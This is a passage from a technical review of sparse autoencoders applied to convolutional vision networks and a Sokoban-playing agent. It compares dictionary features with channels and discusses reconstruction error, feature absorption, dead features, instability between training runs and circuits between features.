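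| Concept | Channel: precision | recall | F1 | SAE feature: precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved boxes and targets | 94.9 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Solved targets | 91.6 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Next move is down | 98.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| Next move is left | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 96.1 | 63.2 | 76.2 |
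| Next move is right | 97.0 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 78.5 | 85.8 |

The SAE feature for targets is marginally better than the channel, and the other five SAE features in the table are worse than their channels. Across the four moves, SAE features trail channels by an average of 5.9% in F1.

Most of the loss is in recall. Out of 1,000 cases in which the agent is about to move left, the SAE feature detects 632 and the channel detects 846. The channel also has more false alarms, about 144 compared with 26. Some of this difference could come from the threshold at which a unit counts as active. TopK may also contribute, because it sets a feature to zero whenever eight others are stronger, and no threshold can recover a zeroed activation. The dictionary may also have split "left" into several features, each covering some of the cases. Counting a move as detected if any of these features fires would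 test this.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained linear probes, which use the labels to find the combination of all channels that best predicts each concept. The probes scored 85.0 for left and 92.2 for right, about the same as the channels, so any linear method had almost nothing to improve for these two moves. The result doesn't show that the SAE failed to separate concepts mixed across channels, because these two were hardly mixed. But the SAE's features detected the moves less well than the channels already did, which is a more direct criticism of SAEs.

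Channel 7 carries two of the seven concepts. It is positive for unsolved boxes and targets and negative for solved targets, while the SAE has a separate feature for each. Calling this channel polysemantic would be misleading, since "solved" and "unsolved" are opposites and a single signed number can represent both. In InceptionV1, a ReLU removes negative values, so a channel cannot use its sign to represent opposites.

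The seven SAE concepts in the comparison do not include the network's plans for moving boxes, which may be its most important representation. Another probe, on the hidden states of all three layers, predicts the directions in which boxes will move later in the game with an F1 of 86.4. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations to alter this plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly in 49% of cases, or 82% when they allowed any alternative direction that avoided an obvious dead end. The absence of these plans from the SAE concepts is not surprising, because an SAE on one layer receives only part of the information that the probe uses.

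### Why the two comparisons disagree

Klindt and colleagues averaged a score over every channel and every dictionary feature, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues compared the best channel for each concept with an SAE feature for the same concept. Their seven concepts involve only 6 of the last layer's 32 channels. If the other 26 are hard to interpret, an average over all channels might favour the SAE even in Sokoban.

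The two measures also favour different features, so neither would be a good substitute for the other. Boards on which the agent is about to move left can have completely different layouts, so the "left" channel might get a poor similarity score despite its F1 of 85. A feature for a texture in photographs can get an excellent similarity score, but its F1 can't be computed unless someone has labelled the texture.

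The networks also differ. Superposition should be more useful when a layer has to represent many more features than it has channels. Sokoban has walls, floors, boxes, targets, an agent and four moves, and each type of tile has its own colour, so 32 channels may be enough for most of what one layer needs to represent. InceptionV1's mixed4c has 512 channels, but it has to help distinguish 1,000 classes of natural images with varied materials, poses and backgrounds.

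The recurrent network's gates also multiply each channel separately, which, like ReLU, makes training more likely to align features with channels. The result may not hold for other game-playing networks, let alone image classifiers.

The ResNet50 result is not a clear example of superposition either. The network had 256 channels in an early layer and only ten classes to distinguish, and K-means beat the channels even in the untrained network. Averaging over the image probably affected the result, because the average in an early layer mostly describes overall colour and texture, and K-means gave its largest improvement in predicting responses from colour. The Sokoban SAEs worked on individual squares, without averaging.

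### Concept labels for photographs

Labelled photographs would make a test like the one in Sokoban possible on ordinary image networks. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares the image regions where a unit is active with hand-drawn outlines of objects, parts and materials. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) extends the method to learned directions.

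Their method groups position vectors into sparse clusters without trying to reconstruct them. Each cluster has a vector $w$ that detects a concept, and they estimate the direction that the concept adds to the activations as

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,\, w \cdot x)}{\mathrm{var}(w \cdot x)}.$$

The two vectors correspond to an SAE feature's encoder vector and decoder direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues also use the rest of the network during training. They encourage the detectors to be uncertain where the network's predictions are uncertain, which favours concepts that affect its output. Their directions often score substantially better on interpretability metrics than those from principal components or NMF. Clustering therefore does well on tests that use labels as well as those that use visual similarity. This makes the K-means result less likely to be a quirk of the index, although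 the two clustering methods are quite different.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of SAE features with labels. It covers only transformers, but it also tests whether several metrics can distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one. An average similarity score for strongly activating images, broadly similar to the index of Klindt and colleagues, barely changed for the untrained SAE, while F1 against human labels clearly dropped.

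The best F1 for each label rises with dictionary size even if the SAE is untrained, because a larger dictionary has more features that could match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also allow up to three features to represent a label together, which raises the scores and partly corrects for split features. In Sokoban, a dictionary with an expansion factor of 16 would have 512 features, compared with 32 channels, so chance matches should have raised the SAE's scores more than the channels' scores.

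A feature may match a label well because it responds to things that often appear with the labeled object. One feature that matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To detect such errors, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, for example by giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. For TopK SAEs on one network, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to these edits. The edited pairs are ordinary images, so the same test could be run on InceptionV1.

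### Matching features between networks

If two networks learn the same features but mix them differently, their channels will not match one to one. Features from good SAEs trained on each network should match much better. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested this on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The test requires no labels or judgements about which images look alike.

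The soft-matching score pairs the units of two networks to maximize their average correlation, using fractional pairings if the networks differ in size. Mixing features within units lowers the score by a predictable amount. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, a unit that represents one feature has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with a partner that mixes that feature equally with two others. If one unit mixes features 1 and 2 equally and its partner mixes 2 and 3 equally, the correlation is 0.5. Separating the features perfectly would raise both correlations to 1.

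Longon and colleagues first trained small networks to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 units. The two 32-unit networks both represented nearly all the features but mixed them differently. With 16 or 32 units, SAE features matched between the two networks much better than units did. With 8 units, SAEs lowered the matching score, possibly because the two networks had not learned the same features. Together with the Sokoban result, this suggests that the number of channels matters less than how many features they have to represent. Thirty-two units are too few for each of 64 features to have its own, but may be enough for a layer of a Sokoban network.

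Longon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on ResNet50 activations from the central position of the feature map. In an intermediate layer, SAE features matched less well than channels did, but in a late layer they matched better. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer's simpler features were already well separated, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits. This would also explain the Sokoban result. It fits less well with Gorton's polysemantic channels in early InceptionV1, though a layer could have a few such channels even if most represent a single feature.

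They also used linear regression to predict one network's channels from the other network. SAE features generally gave better predictions than channels did. But when they used SAE features for both networks, the scores fell below those for channels. Regression can already undo a linear mixture, so separating the features in the target network helps little, and the second SAE adds its own errors.

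Human brain scans gave a similar result. SAE features from a late layer of ResNet50 predicted one person's brain responses to photographs 13.9% better than the layer's channels did, and the pattern was highly consistent in three other people. Better prediction does not show that the brain uses the same features. An SAE applies a nonlinear function to the activations, so its features can help a linear model even if the network does not represent them separately.

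Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs might construct new representations instead of recovering mixed ones. They used an SAE with random weights to control for the larger number of features and their sparsity, but this does not rule out an effect of training the SAEs on the same images. Two SAEs trained on the same photographs could find similar groups of images even if the underlying networks had learned nothing, as K-means did in the untrained ResNet50. Training SAEs on two untrained copies of the network would measure this effect. If their features also matched better than the channels did, the improvement in the trained networks would be weaker evidence of superposition.

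## What is lost in reconstruction

An SAE almost never reconstructs an activation exactly. Longon and colleagues suspected that such errors explain why SAE features from an intermediate layer of ResNet50 matched less well between networks than channels did. The error at one position is the residual,

$$r(p) = x(p) - \hat{x}(p).$$

The residual is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't account for. Someone who studies only the features ignores it, but the later layers still receive it. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), the residual is often among the most important contributors to the result in circuit analysis of language models.

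### Explained variance

Researchers usually summarize the residual by the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and the sums run over all samples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always equals the mean scores 0.

The fraction of variance explained weights each direction by its variance, but a classifier may depend on a direction that varies little. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs using an embedding with two coordinates. The first measures contrast and has a variance of 19. The second is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which gives a variance of 1 if the classes are equally common. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate exactly and replaces the second with its average, zero, explains 19/20 = 95% of the variance. The classifier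 uses only the second coordinate, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Another SAE that reconstructs the second coordinate exactly and loses one unit of variance from the first also explains 95%, but the classifier still gets every image right.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found an extreme case in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer lies along one direction. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along one direction, and the SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. In the cat and dog example, $w$ is 0.95 and the factor is 20, so an SAE that leaves 5% of the total variance unexplained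 has missed all of the remaining variance.

The dominant direction in these language models comes from a few extremely large activations, and InceptionV1 may have nothing comparable. A principal component analysis of each layer would show whether it has a dominant direction.

Averaging over positions creates another gap between explained variance and the effect on the classifier. InceptionV1's classifier uses the average over 49 positions. If the residuals at those positions were independent, their average would be about a seventh as large as a single residual, but if the dictionary lacks a feature that is present at all 49, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Explained variance per position doesn't distinguish between these cases.

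A more direct test replaces the activations with their reconstruction and measures how much worse the network performs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies this test to a language model after splitting the residual into a part that is linearly predictable from the activation and a part that isn't. Each part worsened performance roughly in proportion to its size. In *ReSAE* (2026), SAEs for another language model explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level but preserved the model's predictions better, so ranking dictionaries by explained variance can give the wrong order.

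For InceptionV1, Gorton and Bozoukov report neither explained variance nor the network's accuracy when reconstructions replace the original activations, so readers can't tell how much of the activations in mixed3b or mixed4c the published features account for.

### The ResNet classification test

Olson and colleagues tested whether SAE features keep the information that separates ImageNet's classes. They trained one linear classifier on a network's final embedding and another on the SAE's feature activations, then compared the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet and on four other image sets that use ImageNet's labels. The SAEs in the table have eight features per channel and an L1 coefficient of 0.5. The last two columns give the change in percentage points for two other image encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP.

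| Test images | ResNet embedding, % | ResNet SAE features, % | Change | DINOv2 change | CLIP change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 80.14 | 78.28 | −1.86 | +0.61 | +2.18 |
| New photographs | 68.61 | 66.38 | −2.23 | +0.46 | +2.38 |
| Sketches | 28.75 | 25.37 | −3.38 | +1.20 | +0.33 |
| Photographs selected to be hard | 5.00 | 2.61 | −2.39 | +3.64 | −2.51 |
| Artistic renditions | 27.34 | 23.21 | −4.13 | −8.84 | −1.77 |

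ResNet lost accuracy on all five sets. It lost about 2% of its correct answers on ImageNet, 12% on sketches and almost half on the hard photographs.

In principle, a classifier on the features should do at least as well as one on the reconstruction. If the classifier on the reconstruction gives a class the score $v \cdot \hat{x}$, then giving each feature the weight $v \cdot d_i$ produces the same score, apart from a constant. The ResNet features must therefore have lost useful information, unless the classifier trained badly or overfitted.

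Olson and colleagues attribute the loss to ResNet's training, which used only ImageNet and so produced less general features. More specifically, it seems likely that this training had already made ImageNet's classes easy for a linear classifier to separate, so an SAE could do little to improve the separation and could easily worsen it. DINOv2 and CLIP were trained with other objectives, so an SAE's wider set of nonlinear features could make the classes easier to separate.

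However, DINOv2 has general features and still had the largest loss in the table, on artistic renditions. The SAEs were trained only on ImageNet's training images, most of which are photographs. They may therefore lack features for patterns that are common in paintings but rare in photographs, which would leave those patterns in the residual. This would also explain why ResNet lost more on sketches and renditions than on ImageNet.

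The sparsity penalty may also have been too strong for ResNet. All three encoders had the same penalty coefficient, although its effect depends on the scale of the activations. SAEs trained with no penalty gave about the same accuracy as the original embeddings, so sparsity seems to cause the changes. A different type of SAE would probably not help, since Olson and colleagues found very consistent trends for ResNet across SAE types and dictionary sizes.

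In another experiment, they skipped the activation function when fitting the classifier, and very sparse SAEs regained high accuracy. This suggests that the loss happens when the SAE sets weak features to zero. But the result is almost guaranteed, because without the activation function the encoder is a linear map from the embedding to at least eight times as many numbers, and such a map normally preserves all the information in the embedding.

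Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might raise the scores of the original embeddings. Higher scores would reduce the gains for DINOv2 and CLIP and increase ResNet's loss.

### Class directions in ConvNeXt and ResNet50

*Archetypal SAE* tests whether dictionaries trained on convolutional networks contain directions similar to the classifier's own weight vectors. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the most similar decoder direction, then averaged the similarities over all classes. A TopK SAE on ConvNeXt scored about 0.17 whether it had 512 features or 32,000. On ResNet50 the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. With 32,000 features, the archetypal version that allowed the largest deviations from the data scored 0.56 on ConvNeXt and 0.62 on ResNet50.

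A set of 32,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.09, so the TopK scores are above chance but low. Low scores don't show that the class information is missing, because a dictionary can represent a class vector perfectly without any single feature resembling it. For example, a class vector that is an equal mix of 35 features at right angles to each other has a similarity of only 0.17 to each. A dictionary of parts such as fur, ears and wheels should score low for this reason. The test also favours archetypal SAEs because their directions are close to weighted averages of real activations, and averages over images of one class tend to resemble that class's weight vector.

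In the second test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs on the pooled activations with exactly one feature per object. They then measured how accurately the best single feature and threshold predicted whether each object was present. On ResNet, a TopK SAE averaged 81.5% and an archetypal SAE 96.3%. With 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would score 80%, so the TopK result is poor. The archetypal SAE's higher score shows that the activations contained the information and that the TopK SAE failed to give each object its own feature.

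*SALVE* describes an easier case, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ten classes. Each class had one dominant SAE feature. Reducing the classifier's weights in proportion to the decoder entries of the "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other classes.

### Features that an ideal dictionary cannot contain

Poor training can lose information, but some distortions would remain even if training were perfect. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies dictionaries that minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty, with no limits imposed by an encoder. One result is that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only while another is active.

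The boundary features that Gorton found in mixed3b can illustrate the reason. Let $g$ be the activation of a general boundary feature with direction $d_g$, and let $h$ be the activation of a fur-boundary feature with direction $d_h$. Suppose $h$ is positive only where $g$ is. For a small number $\varepsilon$,

$$g\,d_g + h\,d_h = (g - \varepsilon h)\,d_g + h\,(d_h + \varepsilon d_g).$$

Moving a little of the general feature into the fur feature leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Neither activation becomes negative, because the general feature's activation $g$ is positive wherever the fur feature's activation $h$ is. The penalty on the general feature falls by $\lambda\varepsilon h$. The fur feature's direction gets longer, which raises its penalty by about $\lambda\varepsilon h\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The total penalty therefore falls unless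 the two directions are the same ($\cos\theta = 1$).

Repeating the change keeps lowering the loss until the general feature no longer activates on fur boundaries. This process, called absorption, turns two overlapping categories into separate ones, "fur boundary" and "boundary without fur". In a larger dictionary, the same pressure can cause feature splitting, which produces one feature for fur boundaries, another for feather boundaries, and so on, with no general feature. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one feature covers everything the specific ones leave out.

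Dorrell's condition for two features is more general. If $h$ is sometimes zero and has the average $\bar h$ over all samples, then an optimal dictionary must satisfy

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\,\min_{g=0}\frac{h-\bar h}{\bar h},\ \max_{g=0}\frac{h-\bar h}{\bar h}\,\right],$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only samples in which $g$ is off. Suppose the fur feature is active at strength 1 in 5% of samples. The fraction is then −1 when the feature is off and 19 when it is on. If it never fires without the general feature, the interval shrinks to the single value −1, which again requires identical directions. If it sometimes fires alone, the interval runs from −1 to 19 and allows any angle.

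Even one such sample satisfies the condition, which is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary. Gorton's pair could meet the condition if the fur feature occasionally responded to fur away from any boundary. If it never does, either the general feature should be inactive on fur boundaries or the SAE has not reached an optimum. Measuring how often f/95 is active where the fur feature is active would test this prediction. The theory applies fairly directly to Gorton's loss, because Dorrell shows that Gorton's handling of decoder lengths gives the same optimal dictionaries as fixing them at 1, apart from scaling.

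Dorrell derives a similar condition for the residual. Suppose a dictionary has a general boundary feature but no fur-boundary feature. Since fur boundaries occur only where the general feature is active, an optimal dictionary will usually tilt the general feature's direction towards fur. That feature then partly encodes fur boundaries, even though it appears to represent boundaries in general. A pattern can remain in the residual without affecting the dictionary if it varies widely while each dictionary feature is off. A faint texture that appears on all kinds of objects and backgrounds might be an example. A stronger penalty loosens the condition, so more patterns can stay in the residual.

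Splitting continues as the dictionary grows. As in the earlier two-channel example, one feature pointed directly at a sample has a smaller penalty than two features that share it, so with unlimited features every distinct direction in the data, including each slice of the curve family, could get its own feature. Adding features stops helping when no residual is longer than $\lambda/2$, which is also the shrinkage for a single feature.

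Dorrell tested the two-feature condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2, a language model. None of the 14 million feature pairs violated it on text like the training data, but some did on French text, German text and computer code. ImageNet dictionaries might show the same pattern on sketches. But the theory does not cover TopK, and an SAE's encoder may be unable to reach the ideal dictionary.

### Dead features

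A dead feature never activates, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction and makes the dictionary smaller than it appears. It also tends to stay dead, because an inactive feature gives its encoder weights no gradient and training can't move them in a useful direction (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which proposed TopK SAEs for language models, names dead features as an obstacle to studying very large dictionaries.

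Bozoukov chose TopK and tied weights partly to avoid this problem. TopK has no L1 penalty to push a feature's activations to zero everywhere, and with tied weights, a feature whose decoder direction resembles the data is also likely to activate. Neither measure rules the problem out. In mixed4a, 32 of 8,192 features are active per sample, so the average feature is active on 0.4% of samples, but a feature that never ranks in the top 32 still gets no gradient.

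Tying the encoder and decoder weights may also limit feature absorption. A general boundary feature can stay inactive on fur boundaries only if its encoder vector subtracts the fur direction, and with tied weights the decoder vector must then subtract it too.

Other methods give dead features a gradient, for example by training them to predict the residual. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses this approach and counts a feature as dead if it was not selected for any of the last 10 million activations. No run had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

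Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov gives a count of dead features, though Gorton mentions that part of the training set-up seemed to help avoid them. For comparison, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports 55 dead features in an ImageNet SAE on DINOv3 and 231 in one on SigLIP 2, both vision transformers. Including features active less than once in 10 million samples raises the counts to 166 and 600. A feature that rare would fire about once in Gorton's 13 million distinct vectors, so separating dead features from rare ones requires a very large sample.

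### Instability between training runs

Two SAEs can explain the same share of variance with different dictionaries. To compare two dictionaries, Fel and colleagues pair their features so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They also report explained variance for the same methods on DINOv2.

| Method on DINOv2 | Explained variance, % | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 83.9 | 0.71 |
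| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| NMF variant without a sign limit on directions | 67.4 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the features recur and half are new. The average would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner with a similarity of 0.5, so the full distribution of similarities would be more informative. They plot the trade-off between stability and reconstruction for four models, probably the four in their reconstruction plots, which include ConvNeXt.

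The L1 penalty may make dictionaries more stable between training runs. Delisle and Tan found that only 6.4% of the 50 most important features in a TopK SAE on GPT-2 recurred between runs. Adding a penalty on the size of activations raised this to 94.9% and barely changed sparsity or reconstruction. Without the penalty, several partly aligned features can reconstruct the dominant direction as well as a single aligned one. Gorton's L1 dictionaries might therefore be more reproducible than Bozoukov's TopK dictionaries, but neither author compared dictionaries trained with different random seeds.

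*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) measured stability on three convolutional networks, though not for SAEs. It extracted directions for one class at a time from different subsets of images. On ResNet50, the mismatch between subsets was 0.14 for NMF, 0.08 for K-means and 0.38 for principal components, and the relative reconstruction errors were 0.57, 0.66 and 0.54 respectively. The low mismatch for NMF supports the claim by Colin and colleagues that it is fairly stable, but if the error is a ratio of lengths, NMF also lost about a third of the squared magnitude.

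### Which losses have measurements on convolutional networks

| Loss | Evidence from convolutional networks | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Plots for SAEs on ConvNeXt; figures for NMF on three networks; none for InceptionV1 SAEs | Figures for DINOv2 and language models |
| Class information | Accuracy on ResNet features; similarity to class vectors on ConvNeXt and ResNet50 | Accuracy for DINOv2 and CLIP |
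| Error hidden by one dominant direction | Inferred | Language models |
| Splitting and absorption | Inferred; Gorton's boundary pair is a possible case | Theory, synthetic data and language models |
| Dead features | No counts for InceptionV1 | Counts for vision transformers |
| Instability of SAEs | Probably a plot for ConvNeXt; none for InceptionV1 | Figures for DINOv2 and language models |

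## Reading circuits between dictionary features

A dictionary describes one layer at a time. It can list a curve feature in mixed3b, but it doesn't show how the network computes that feature from the layer below, which is what the Circuits project was meant to find out. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them in the original network. They mostly used single channels as the features, and a weight between two channels is hard to interpret when each channel has several meanings. If every dictionary feature had one meaning, the weight between two of them would be much easier to interpret.

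### How InceptionV1 computes a curve

The curve channels of mixed3b are the best-known circuit in InceptionV1. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from the previous layer. The channels use a 5×5 filter, so each pair of input and output channels has a small map of 25 weights. Olah and colleagues found that the map between two curve detectors with the same orientation has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve. The later channel therefore responds most when short curves lie end to end along a longer one.

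When the input detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve's tangent are negative. The whole map rotates from one output channel to the next, as Olah and colleagues showed with four detectors 90° apart. They picked those four for their clean weights and even spacing, so other maps are probably messier.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues used this account to build a small network from scratch. Their artificial curve channels responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm they read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves. The natural channels may do more than this, because they also have many small weights whose role nobody has worked out.

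Weights can also reveal a channel's rare second meaning. That meaning may not appear in a few hundred example photographs, but something in the weights has to cause it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a cause among the larger weights of the curve channels.

### The weight between two features

The same kind of map exists for dictionary features. Let $W(\Delta)$ be the slice of the convolution kernel at offset $\Delta$, a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. If feature $i$ is active at position $p+\Delta$ with strength $f_i$, it contributes $f_i d_i$ to the input there, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The kernel turns this into $f_i W(\Delta) d_i$ at position $p$ of the next layer. Feature $j$ in the next layer has an encoder vector $e_j$, so if we ignore the ReLU, its reading changes by $f_i$ times

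$$V_{ji}(\Delta) = e_j^{\top}\, W(\Delta)\, d_i .$$

This is the feature-to-feature weight. A 3×3 kernel gives nine such numbers for each pair of features and a 5×5 kernel gives 25.

The layers conv2d1 and conv2d2 would be a good place to start, since only a 3×3 convolution and its ReLU separate them. Gorton trained dictionaries of 256 and 768 features on these layers, which gives 256 × 768 × 9, or about 1.8 million, weights between features, 16 times as many as between channels. Gorton's SAEs don't fix the lengths of decoder directions, so the size of each weight $V_{ji}$ depends partly on an arbitrary length. It is therefore better to multiply each weight by the input feature's typical activation before comparing them.

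A case with two channels in each layer shows what the ReLU does. Suppose that at one offset

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d_i = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W d_i = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 1.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An encoder vector of (1, 0) reads only the first channel, so the feature-to-feature weight is −0.2. If this input acts alone and the channel starts from zero, the ReLU turns −0.2 into 0 and the input has no effect, so an inhibitory weight matters only when something else has excited the channel.

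| Input to the first channel from everything else | Output without feature $i$ | Output with feature $i$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Positive weights can be wrong too. An encoder vector of (0.71, 0.71) reads both channels and predicts an effect of about 1.2, but the input acting alone from zero has an effect of about 1.34, because the ReLU removes the negative part before the encoder is applied. Channels with a single meaning have this problem only at their own ReLU, whereas a dictionary feature that combines 50 channels depends on which of them are on and then on its own threshold.

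### Where the product goes wrong

Most InceptionV1 layers are connected by more than one convolution. In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, the 1×1 reduction adds another set of weights and another ReLU. The usual approach is to multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore that ReLU. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call the result expanded weights. They prefer this to reading the reduced channels, which are often polysemantic because they compress so much information into so few dimensions.

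The 5×5 branch of mixed4c first reduces the 512 channels of mixed4b to 24. Bozoukov's SAE has 32 active features at each position of mixed4b, so the branch cannot respond to all of them independently.

Expanded weights can also cancel. Suppose $l$ and $r$ are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right of a position. One unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l)$, and a boundary detector adds them. The detector responds when only one side has fine texture, but the expanded weight from $l$ is 1 − 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that $l$ has no effect. *Visualizing Weights* reports a real case in which channel 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the inputs of a boundary detector in mixed3b, but its expanded weights to the detector cancel.

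Max pooling causes a different error because it picks the largest value of each channel separately. Suppose one position has the vector (0.6, 0.8), from a single feature at strength 1, and its neighbour has (0.7, 0). Pooling gives (0.7, 0.8), which matches neither. No fixed weight can describe this, since the position with the largest value varies between images and channels. InceptionV1's early layers also have local response normalization, which divides each channel by a quantity that depends on the activity of nearby channels, so the same feature has a smaller effect when those channels are active.

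A ResNet's skip connections add each block's input to the output of its convolutions. If we ignore the ReLUs, a block computes $x + Wx$, and the weight between a feature before it and a feature after it is $e_j^{\top}(I+W)d_i = e_j^{\top}d_i + e_j^{\top}Wd_i$. The first term is large whenever both dictionaries contain the same feature, even if the block's convolutions don't act on it. Separating the two terms would show whether the block computes the later feature or passes it on.

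Even where the product is accurate, a large weight may connect features that are never active together. Suppose a fur feature has a weight of 5 to a dog-head feature, and the direction for printed letters has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction for fur. If the rest of the letter direction has no effect, letters get a weight of 1 to dog heads. A list of the dog-head feature's largest weights might then include letters, although letters rarely appear next to dogs. A better ranking would multiply each weight by the input feature's average activation at that offset when the output feature is active. If that average is 2 for fur and 0.01 for letters, the contributions are 10 and 0.01.

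### Removing a feature and measuring the change

Ablation avoids many of these problems because it uses the network's own computation. For a dictionary feature, it has four steps:

1. Run an image through the network as far as the earlier layer, and record where feature $i$ is active.
2. Subtract $f_i d_i$ from the position vectors there, leaving everything else unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.
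3. Run the next layer on both the original and the altered activations.
4. Encode both results with the next layer's SAE and compare the activations of each feature.

The result includes the effects of every ReLU, pooling step and normalization between the two layers. But it holds only for the images tested, and it can miss redundant causes. If two positions tie for the maximum in a pooling window, removing either one changes nothing. Subtracting a feature can also give a channel a negative value, which a ReLU never outputs. With a TopK SAE, a later feature ranked just below the top K can jump from zero to full strength when another feature falls slightly, even though the input to the feature that jumped is unchanged.

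Sharma's ablations of aircraft features measured the classifier's scores and not the features of another layer, so they do not reveal any circuit.

### Pruned circuits

Researchers have tested circuits more thoroughly for channels than for dictionary features. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for a small set of kernels (each the weights between one input channel and one output channel) that preserves one channel's activations. They estimate each kernel's importance by multiplying its output by the gradient of the target channel, then keep the most important kernels and set the rest to zero. They do not retrain the network, so the circuit must already exist in it.

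The tests covered 60 channels in each of four networks: AlexNet, VGG11, an Inception network and ResNet18. Choosing kernels by any of three gradient-based importance scores preserved activations better than choosing them by the size of their weights, which supports the worry about reading a circuit from its largest weights. For one channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, cutting 12,864 kernels to 13 still gave activations highly correlated with the originals. Other channels deteriorated quickly as more kernels were removed.

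Their measure of success is lenient because it is the absolute value of the correlation between the original and pruned activations. A circuit that halved every activation, or flipped its sign, would get a perfect score. They also appear to score each circuit on the same 2,000 images they used to choose its kernels.

Pruning can separate the causes of a polysemantic channel without a dictionary. Hamblin and colleagues grouped the images that activate one channel and found separate subcircuits for terriers and for metal. An SAE would ideally give terriers and metal different directions, whereas pruning finds the different paths that lead to the same channel. The two methods could be combined because the pruning formula accepts any direction as its target, although Hamblin and colleagues tested it only on channels. For example, a researcher could target the encoder vector of one of Gorton's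 curve features to find the kernels that the feature depends on.

Other circuit methods for vision networks also don't use SAEs. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) links channels of ResNet50 that depend on each other and respond to related content, and finds several circuits for a single image. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) is closer to a dictionary method. It groups image regions by their activations in each layer, uses the centre of each group as a concept, and estimates how much earlier concepts contribute to later ones.

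### Dictionary circuits in mixed4 and mixed5

There seem to be only two published examples of circuits between SAE features in InceptionV1. Gorton found a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b in the 2024 exploration of late layers. Bozoukov cites it as evidence that SAEs can find circuits where polysemantic channels had limited earlier work, but does not identify the features involved or report a test of the connection.

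The spatial maps between these two layers are probably less informative than those for curves. *Visualizing Weights* reports that the weights of mixed5b form horizontal bands, a pattern typical of the last layers in networks that end by averaging over the whole grid. A banded map can show that an input matters more above a position than below it, but it shows little about left and right. Unlike the weights for a curve, which form a curve, the weights for a dog's face would therefore not form the shape of a face.

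Bozoukov's own circuit covers three layers:

| Layer | Features in the circuit |
|---|---|
| mixed4b | Animals facing left; animals facing right |
| mixed4c | Animal faces |
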